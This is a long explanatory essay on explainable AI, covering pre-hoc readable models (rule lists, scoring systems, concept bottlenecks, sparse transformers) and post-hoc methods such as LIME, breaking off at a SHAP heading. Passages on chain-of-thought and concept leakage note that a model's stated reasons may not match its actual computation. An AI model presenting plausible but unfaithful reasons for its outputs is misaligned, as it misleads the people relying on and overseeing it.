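# Pre-hoc and post-hoc explanations of AI, and whether explanations improve performance and trust

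## What is explained, and what explanations are meant to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or are affected by them. Some researchers build models simple enough for people to understand directly. This is called pre-hoc explanation, though many authors call it ante-hoc explanation or inherent interpretability. Others use a separate procedure to explain a finished model that people cannot understand directly, which is called post-hoc explanation. Supporters hope that explanations will help people make better decisions and trust AI when trust is warranted. Critics of post-hoc explanation argue that it may misdescribe the model and lead people to trust the model more than they should.

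### A loan application

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 past loans, including which borrowers repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a formula, called a trained model, that links facts the bank knew about each borrower to whether the borrower later defaulted. These facts are the model's input features. Here they are income, existing debt, late payments in the last two years, and years in the current job. A new applicant earns $38,000 and has three late payments. The model uses her features to compute a prediction, a 27% chance of default. The bank turns her down because it lends to nobody above 20%.

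A local explanation covers only her case, for instance that the three late payments raised her figure more than anything else did. A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, for instance that late payments usually weigh more than income. A global explanation can be true of the model and still be a poor guide to a particular person. Income may matter little for most applicants, for example, but decide the case of someone with a very low income.

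Whether an explanation is good also depends on who wants it. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide deck from the US military's research agency, distinguishes between developers, who use explanations to modify a system, end users, who need help with a decision, and regulators, who check that decisions meet the rules. Loan applicants are another audience, and may want a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the bank would have lent to an applicant if she had made one late payment instead of three. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared people's preferences in online advertising and loan applications and found that counterfactuals were unpopular, except after a bad outcome such as a refused loan.

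If the bank's model is a black box, none of these people can get an explanation by reading it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula private. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity, so a deep neural network with millions of parameters is still a black box after it is published.

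### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust

Suppose the bank gives the applicant's late payments as its reason, and she finds this convincing, but the model reached its figure mainly from her postcode. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision and was trained on justifications written by humans. This training rewards text that reads well but doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the model did. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. This argument is strong, because an explanation that sounds odd at least puts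 the reader on guard.

An unfaithful explanation can still help people predict what a model will do. If late payments cluster in certain postcodes, a clerk who is wrong about which of the two the model relies on will still predict most of its refusals correctly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) measures an explanation's usefulness by how well it lets an evaluator predict the model's behaviour on inputs the evaluator has not seen, so an explanation can score high even if it misdescribes how the model works.

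Trust is an attitude, and is also distinct from reliance, which means acting on the AI's advice. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes trust in decision-support AI as confidence that the model performs correctly and logically. A loan officer may say she has little trust in a model but follow its advice because she is short of time, or praise it in a questionnaire but regularly overrule it. Following the AI's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance.

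*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) lists increasing trust in AI among the goals of the field, but more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. An explanation that made the loan officer more confident in every prediction would therefore do harm when the prediction was bad, whereas a helpful explanation would lower the officer's trust in those cases.

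### Three uses of "pre-hoc" and "post-hoc"

Writers use this pair of words for three contrasts that have little to do with one another.

Explanations are usually distinguished by how they are produced. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes post-hoc explanation as pairing a black box with a separate explanation method, and the alternative as replacing the black box with a model whose decision process is accessible from the start. For example, a bank deciding on loans could use a short rule list, such as "refuse if there are more than two late payments and debt exceeds half of income; otherwise lend", which both makes the decision and explains it. Or the bank could train a neural network and then apply a second procedure, such as one that scores each input feature's share in the prediction. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016)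 expresses the distinction as two questions: how does the model work, and what else can it tell me? He adds that the two categories overlap, since some post-hoc techniques examine a model's own parameters and so give information about how it works.

Explanations also differ in when the user sees them. The bank's software might show the loan officer the main factors first and reveal the 27% only after she has formed a view, or it might show the figure at once with the factors underneath. Both designs can use the same explanation, whether it comes from a rule list or from a procedure run on a neural network. A post-hoc explanation that the officer reads before she sees the prediction is therefore "pre-hoc" in timing but post-hoc in construction. If a report of an experiment uses only one of these words, readers can't tell whether it refers to timing or construction.

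If the officer gives the application to a language model, it may write out several steps of reasoning and end with "refuse", or it may write "refuse" and give reasons when she asks for them. Researchers call the text that comes before the answer a chain of thought. Because it comes first, it looks like the reasoning that produced the answer, and it may have influenced the answer. But the network that wrote it is still unreadable, and Atf and Lewis, citing earlier experiments, warn that such text may not give the actual reasons for a prediction. A chain of thought is therefore not a pre-hoc explanation in the usual sense, which requires the model itself to be readable. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* reports that authors use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but use "ante-hoc" loosely, sometimes for any case in which the same model produces the explanation and the prediction.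 A chain of thought would count as ante-hoc in that loose sense. It is clearer to use "pre-hoc" and "post-hoc" only for how an explanation comes about, "timing" for whether it appears before or after the answer, and "chain of thought" for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

Even the usual sense has awkward cases. A credit model might consist of a thousand if-then rules, all in plain English, which people can read directly without a second procedure to explain them. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work out its output, decomposable if each component makes sense separately, and algorithmically transparent if a person can understand the procedure that trained it. The credit model is decomposable but not simulatable. As *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out,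 nobody can calculate a decision from a very large number of simple rules by thought alone. Rudin cites a limit of seven items, plus or minus two, on what people can handle at once. Researchers who compare readable models build in such limits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

*Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* suggests extracting rules, typical cases and counterfactuals from the structure of a decision tree that has grown too large. This amounts to a post-hoc explanation of a model that its builders meant to be readable. A model with a thousand rules is a black box as a whole, but it has an advantage over a neural network because it can still supply a faithful local explanation. If it tries its rules in order and rule 412 rejects an applicant, then that rule decided her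 case, given that the previous 411 did not apply. How readable a model is depends on its size and its reader as much as on its type.

### MYCIN and the first explanation systems

Interest in explaining AI predates black-box models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections using rules the researchers had obtained from medical experts. One rule was that if the gram stain of the organism is negative and its shape is coccus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premises definitely hold.

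In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how a physician could question MYCIN. In their sample consultation, the program prompts for whether the infection began in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW shows where an earlier finding came from. For the oxygen result, it gives the number of the rule responsible. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. MYCIN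 could do this because it kept a record, the history tree, of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. Its explanations were English translations of rules that had actually run. The program could use the same readable rules to answer the physician's questions mid-consultation, before any diagnosis, or afterwards.

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN team, the programmer Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in code. At the weekly meetings, his colleagues saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. A later survey of 200 physicians found that they considered high-quality explanation the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system, but it did not test whether explanations made them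 better at treating patients.

By then the team had five reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These goals can conflict. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe write that one function of a good explanation is that it may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate. This helps when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, a persuasive explanation removes the last safeguard, which is the physician's surprise.

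MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but they could show only which rule the program had applied, not why the rule was good medicine. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why one simple rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline and young children, was so hard to understand. The rule left out its medical reason, which is that the drug can discolour growing teeth. Clancey's earlier report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argues that rules like MYCIN's are condensed versions of underlying models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. Rudin makes the same distinction for modern systems, separating explanations of how a model works, which is all a faithful explanation provides, from explanations of how the world works.

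### DARPA's programme

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes early rule-based systems as able to trace their own inferences but too brittle for the real world. The models that replaced them construct their own internal representations from data and perform far better, but they are opaque. In response, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, the programme aimed to produce more explainable models while keeping prediction accuracy high, and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The word "appropriately" makes the goal warranted trust rather than more trust.

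Gunning and Aha list three strategies for making AI explainable. "Interpretable models" were pre-hoc. "Model induction" was post-hoc and involved experimenting with a finished black box to infer an approximate, explainable model of it. "Deep explanation" included both pre-hoc and post-hoc changes to neural networks, from training a network to learn more explainable features to training a second network to write explanations for the first. Eleven teams developed techniques and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan called for experiments in which people did a task using the explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, or using an ordinary system without explanations. Evaluators would measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. Comparing the same system with and without its explanations separates the effect of the explanations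 from the effect of having AI advice.

*DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the programme's retrospective, is more cautious in its claims than the programme was at launch. It reports no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. The psychology team had hoped to build a computational model of explanation but had to settle for descriptive ones. The organisers also dropped their plan to test every team on common problems and let the teams work across many domains. This gave the programme breadth but left little basis for ranking the methods.

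The retrospective is more positive about accuracy. The programme had assumed a tension between how well a model predicts and how well people can understand it, but Gunning and colleagues report some evidence that work on explanation can make models more accurate. Turek describes an image classifier that compares the evidence for its initial prediction with the evidence from its training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and by 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft. These gains in the model's performance do not show whether people make better decisions after reading an explanation.

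The programme ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom worked through the tasks unsupervised, often online. Turek reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for help to matter. Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it pools very different tasks. The people who ran the programme also reported its results, though they had little reason to invent the finding that explanations sometimes make performance worse.

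People's preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it works. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants recognised the AI's errors better with inductive explanations, which work from similar examples, but they preferred and trusted deductive explanations, which work from general rules. An experimenter who measured only trust would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors. DARPA's promise therefore raises three questions that each need separate evidence: whether the explanation is true of the model, whether it improves the reader's decisions, and whether it produces warranted trust.

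## Pre-hoc explanation: models built to be readable

People who can read a model directly do not need to check whether a separate explanation of it is accurate. Rudin prefers readable models largely for this reason, since she holds that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. But an algorithm that only minimises errors will rarely produce a readable model. Rudin notes that common decision-tree algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Builders who want a readable model therefore have to change what the algorithm minimises.

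### A price on every rule

The simplest change is to charge for size. In Rudin's formulation, the algorithm searches for the model with the smallest value of

error rate on the training data + λ × size of the model

For a list of rules, the size is the number of rules. The builder chooses λ (lambda), the increase in the error rate she would accept to make the list one rule shorter. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a four-rule list misclassifies 18% of the bank's past loans, for a total of 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. The algorithm would leave out a fifth rule that cut errors to 17.5%, because the total would rise to 0.225. If the rule cut errors to 16.5%, the total would fall to 0.215 and the algorithm would add it. With 50,000 loans, each rule has to correct at least 500 predictions on balance. According to *Learning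 Fair Rule Lists* (2019), the penalty also limits overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data that don't recur in new cases.

Finding the list with the lowest total is hard because even 122 possible conditions give about 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of them. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm, CORELS, that avoids checking every list. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides it, so later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. The mistakes made by the first few rules, plus the penalty for those rules, therefore set a minimum total for every list that begins with them. If that minimum is higher than the total of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards all of those lists. It generally finds the best list in seconds and takes about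 ten minutes to prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data. Older algorithms, which add one condition at a time, give no such proof. If one of their lists performs badly, the builder can't tell whether rule lists are unsuited to the problem or the search missed a good one.

### Three rules and a secret score

CORELS produced this list from the records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial:

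1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A hypothetical defendant, Daniel, is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 fits him, so the model predicts arrest. He can see that the model would not have predicted arrest if he had only one prior offence or were 24. If one of the offences on his record belongs to somebody else, he knows that the mistake changed the prediction. His lawyer can also point out that a man of 30 with three prior offences gets the opposite prediction, and ask the court whether that makes sense.

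COMPAS would give Daniel a number from 1 to 10, based on more than 130 factors. The questionnaire asks, for example, how often he has moved in the past year and whether one of his parents ever went to jail. Because the formula is secret, he can't find out which answers mattered. Rudin calculates that if people enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) lists people with significant criminal histories who got low COMPAS scores for violence. Without the formula, outsiders can't tell whether such a score reflects a typing error or the model working as intended. Judges may also be unaware that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. The three rules ignore it too, but anyone who reads them can see that.

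Angelino and colleagues compared the accuracy of the lists with that of COMPAS on 6,907 people. They split the records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They used λ = 0.005, which gave lists almost identical to the one above. The lists correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge within two years 66.5% of the time. COMPAS was correct 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one part of the data to another, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Neither result is impressive, since always predicting no new charge would have been correct 54% of the time.

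The comparison somewhat favours CORELS because it learned from the same county's records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS in advance. But Angelino and colleagues also trained eight other algorithms on these records, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences. All received the same coarse age bands and counts of offences, which may have left a complex model little more to learn from, although COMPAS had far more information and did no better.

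Readability doesn't make a model fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black people than for white people. CORELS's three rules don't mention race, so the difference must come from age, sex and prior offences. Black people in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 recorded crimes on average, against 2.6 for white people. Critics can therefore directly debate whether a court should use those facts. With COMPAS, they must first establish what the model uses, which was disputed after ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, accused it of racial bias in 2016.

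### Points and curves

A rule list like this one gives Daniel a verdict but no probability. With a scoring system, a type of model common in medicine, the user adds up a few whole-number points and looks up the risk for the total. Rudin reproduces a five-item system for predicting arrest within three years of release. Its items include one point for at least two prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or older. If Daniel leaves prison at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, he scores 2 points, for a risk of 73.1%. At 25 he would score 1 point, for a risk of 50%.

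The table of risks follows the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), where e is about 2.72. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by 2.72. Going from 1 point to 2 adds 23 percentage points of risk, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 7, so a user who reads the points as equal steps in risk will be misled. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and points. It uses the same kind of penalty as CORELS, with a penalty of λ for every item with a non-zero score, and allows only whole-number points from −10 to 10. Rounding the output of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers is easier but tends to be less accurate.

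An additive model replaces the points with curves. The bank's version would be

score = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments) + f₄(years in job)

where the algorithm learns each function f from the data. The loan officer can look at the curve for late payments and see, for instance, that it is flat up to two and then rises steeply. For a particular applicant, she can read off four numbers that, with the starting value, add up exactly to the model's score. But in this form an extra late payment changes the score by the same amount for rich and poor applicants alike. If that is wrong, the builder can add a function of two features together, but the officer then has to read a surface instead of a curve.

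### Prototypes and concepts

A penalty on the number of features doesn't help with photographs, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin instead starts from how experts explain pictures to one another, which is by pointing to parts of them. She describes a similar network, built by Chen, Li and colleagues, that learns to select parts of its training photographs as prototypes, such as a typical blue jay's head or feathers. It then compares parts of each new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the user sees the comparisons that produced the prediction, with the bird's head, throat and feathers shown next to the prototypes they resembled and a map of where each resemblance was found.

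A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design as two steps. A network first turns the input into a value for each concept, and a second function, usually a weighted sum, turns those values into a prediction. Suppose a bird classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for "yellow breast" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". If the weights for goldfinch are 2 and −1.5, the goldfinch score is 1.8 − 0.15 = 1.65. A user who sees that the beak is hooked can change 0.1 to 1, which lowers the score to 0.3.

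To train such a model, builders need each training example labelled with the concepts it contains as well as the correct answer. Li and Huai (2026) write in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that labelling the concepts takes so much expert work that it has limited the use of these models. Some builders have language models label the concepts instead, but those labels are less certain. Li and Huai propose measuring that uncertainty and accounting for it in training.

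### Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA, like others, assumed that readable models predict less well. Its 2016 call for proposals included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She claims that there is no necessary trade-off between the two, which still allows for one in particular cases.

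Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables with columns for income or age, where each column has a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but a readable additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable models and explained black boxes, and says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. This is the experience of one researcher who specialises in readable models rather than a survey of the field.

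Rudin adds that published comparisons exaggerate the gap, because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The same bias could favor readable models. In the Broward County tests, Angelino and colleagues ran seven of the eight rival algorithms on their default settings.

Readable models may also improve accuracy indirectly by exposing faults in the data. The New York project's records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. Rudin reports that the team gained far more from interpreting results, correcting the data and retraining than from changing the algorithm. She also cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment, not the patient. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explained black box would have revealed this.

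Rudin's theoretical argument is about the "Rashomon set", which is all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is within a chosen distance of the best. When data are limited and noisy, many different models may fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The Broward County results are consistent with this, since nine very different algorithms performed about equally well. But the argument only makes a simple, accurate model likely and doesn't guarantee one, and such a model may be hard to find. The argument is most convincing for outcomes that nobody can predict well, such as re-arrest. When the input almost determines the answer, such as when identifying a bird from a clear photograph, far fewer models come close to the best, and a short list of rules about pixels won't be among them.

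With a large Rashomon set, a bank may also have to choose between several readable models that are equally accurate but produce different reasons for an applicant. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. However, the reason the applicant receives then depends partly on the bank's choice. That reason accurately describes the chosen model, but an equally accurate model might have produced a different reason or approved the loan.

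Other researchers are less optimistic about accuracy. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) says that readable models sometimes match black boxes but more often perform worse on complicated tasks. It therefore proposes using a readable model for the cases it handles well and a black box for the rest.

A more recent result on credit data suggests that part of the accuracy gap comes from training rather than readability. In *Pre Hoc and Co Hoc Explainability*, Acun and Nasraoui (2025) train a readable model and a black box to agree. In the "pre hoc" method, the readable model guides the black box's training, while in the "co hoc" method the two learn together. The researchers tested both methods on credit risk and film recommendations and report that neither made the black box less accurate. Co hoc training also made the readable model up to 3% more accurate without making it harder to read, as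 one would expect from Rudin's argument.

"Pre hoc" training doesn't give a pre-hoc explanation in the usual sense, because a black box still makes the predictions. Acun and Nasraoui found that their readable model matched the black box's predictions more closely than LIME, a popular post-hoc method, did. But matching those predictions doesn't mean the readable model reaches them in the same way.

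### Images and language

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where the raw inputs have no meaning by themselves. She reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, though harder to train. Her case depends on a broad definition of "readable" that varies with the subject. A prototype network that displays similar bird heads is readable in a much weaker sense than a model made of three rules.

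Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer test using text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, they added a concept layer to existing language models. To sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, for example, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". A second program scored how closely each review matched each concept, and the model learned to reproduce those scores. A weighted sum of the model's scores gave the answer. Training took about as long as for an ordinary model.

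They also built a version that writes text. They judged its fluency by perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. The table compares both versions with ordinary black-box models.

| Dataset | Sorting accuracy: concepts | Sorting accuracy: black box | Perplexity of written text: concepts | Perplexity of written text: black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
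| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.1% | 94.6% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.1% | 97.8% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AGnews (news topics) | 94.5% | 95.1% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 99.3% | 99.2% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The concept models came within one percentage point of the black boxes at classifying text, and beat them on two datasets. They had worse perplexity than the black boxes when generating text on three of the four datasets, and almost double on Yelp. Sun and colleagues consider these differences in perplexity unimportant because text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of around 500.

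The bigger problem is that the concepts explain little of what a writing model produces. No short list can cover everything that goes into choosing the next word, so the model has an unreadable layer next to the concept layer. Sun and colleagues trained the unreadable layer to carry no information about the concepts, so that the model couldn't bypass the concept layer. But in these tests the concepts were only the categories of each dataset, such as sport or business. A user can see that the model is writing about sport, and can switch it to business, but can't see why it chose one word over another.

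### What a readable model can hide

One objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage. A concept's value is usually a number rather than a yes or no, so training can pack extra information into it. A bird classifier might learn to give "yellow breast" 0.91 for one species and 0.87 for another. The weighted sum would then use a difference unrelated to yellowness, but the user would see only the concept's name. Leakage has become a research topic, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites at least four papers with the word in their titles.

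Sun and colleagues' text-sorting model shows how this can happen. Before training, they corrected the concept scores by setting a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed it for a class other than the text's correct one. A positive review that complains about high prices therefore gets zero for "overpriced", because that concept is listed for the negative class. From such examples, the model learns a score that means something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, closing most of the gap with the black box. Part of the model's accuracy may therefore come from blurring what its concepts mean.

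They also found that removing "overpriced" from the model changed its prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews clearly contained the idea. It may have been wrong about the other 21%, but the value for "overpriced" may also carry more information than its name suggests.

Prototypes can mislead because the network learns its own measure of similarity, which need not match a person's. A birdwatcher who sees two heads side by side may assume that the network matched them by the stripe on the crown, when it responded to the blurred background or the brightness. Rudin criticises maps that highlight the important parts of an image because they show which part a network uses but not how it uses it. A prototype narrows the possibilities by adding an example, but it still doesn't show how the network uses that part.

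A readable rule can also depend on an unreadable input. "Refuse if the credit score is below 600" is clear, but if an outside agency calculates the score with a secret formula, part of the decision is still unexplained. Concept bottlenecks have this problem by design, because an ordinary neural network decides whether a bird's breast is yellow. For related reasons, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classes concept bottlenecks as ante-hoc but distinguishes them from inherently interpretable models, which need no special intervention in their design.

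*GFGE* (2026) points out that even when a model is fully readable, somebody still has to communicate the relevant result to the person who needs it. Daniel needs to know which of the three rules applied to him, and a lawyer may have to tell him.

### Readable neural networks

Some researchers accept that large networks will remain in use and try to make parts of them readable. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) argues against both explaining black boxes and returning to traditional models. It calls for explanations that arrive within seconds, reflect what the network did, suggest a useful action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases.

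Their main design, InterpretCC, sorts the input features into groups that people find meaningful. For each case, one part of the network selects the groups that matter, and a separate small network handles each selected group. Easy cases use few features, so their explanations are short, while hard cases can use more. Swamy and colleagues say the design aims to guarantee with 100% certainty that the explanation is accurate. But the guarantee covers only which features reached the small networks, not how those networks combined them. A feature that wasn't selected might also affect the result if the network used it to make the selection. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy, if any, the design loses.

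Their second design, I2MD, compares versions of a model saved at different points in training to show when it learned each skill. This comparison can help developers correct a model's weaknesses, but it is too slow to run with each prediction.

Steerling-8B, from Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, is the largest attempt to date to build concepts into a language model. It has about eight billion parameters and a vocabulary of more than 33,000 concepts. An automated system extracted these concepts from millions of documents and used them to label the training text. A concept layer sits just before the model's output, and the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that the concepts don't cover. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

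The extra layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without it, and report that it reduced performance only slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because Steerling-8B was both built to be readable and trained with less computation, the comparison can't show how much either affected its performance. The figures also come from the developer. The sum is exact, but its terms are only as meaningful as the automated labels, and the billions of parameters that calculate the concept values remain unreadable.

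OpenAI researchers have also tried to make the inside of a network readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the connections between their components to zero. In the sparsest models, about one connection in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the model able to do the task. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models of similar ability.

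One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, which requires the same mark, single or double, at both ends. The whole circuit has 12 components and nine connections. An early layer calculates two values at the opening mark, one for whether it is a quotation mark and one for which kind it is. A later layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

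Gao and colleagues also predicted mistakes by reading a circuit. One model computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The prediction is better evidence for the explanation than plausibility alone, because they could test it.

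These models need far more computation than Steerling-8B. Gao and colleagues estimate that the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made it easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of connections improved both readability and capability. The researchers studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. They needed a separate procedure to extract the circuits from the trained model, so a design meant to be readable still depended on some post-hoc analysis. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining connections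 can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

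## Post-hoc explanation: how the main methods work

A bank that keeps its black-box model can still test it by changing an application slightly and running the model again to see whether the prediction changes. Most post-hoc methods do this systematically, and some also use the model's internal calculations. These methods usually produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on assumptions its users rarely see, such as what to compare the case with.

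### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates which features push a prediction up or down in cases close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, so it uses only the model's predictions. For the applicant with a 27% risk of default, it would go like this:

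1. Make several thousand variants of her application by changing some of the values.
2. Run the black box on each variant and record the predicted risk.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the further the variant is from her real application.
4. Fit a simple formula to the recorded predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and count errors on the heavily weighted variants most.

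The fitted formula is a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation. They might show, for instance, that each late payment adds about five percentage points of risk. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g with the smallest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the black box, z is a variant, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to rule out any formula with more than a chosen number of features. CORELS also minimises errors plus a penalty for size, but it counts wrong predictions about real people as errors, whereas LIME counts mismatches with the black box. A LIME surrogate can therefore fit perfectly even if the black box is wrong about who will default.

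The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the real case and σ (sigma) is a width that someone has to choose. A variant at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02. Suppose the applicant's risk would stay at 27% for any income between $33,000 and $43,000 but fall steeply above that. Income would get a coefficient near zero if σ is small but look important if σ is large. Both surrogates may fit their own neighbourhood well, so we can't tell from the data alone which one the applicant should see.

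For text and images, LIME removes words or greys out patches instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one message revealed a fault that was not visible from the accuracy figure. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

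The choice of pieces limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out patches can't reveal this, since the tone is everywhere. A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "late payments matter only when debt is high". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matched the black box on the variants and showing users the result. Because the variants are random, a second run may give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this kind of uncertainty.

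### SHAP: averaging over every order

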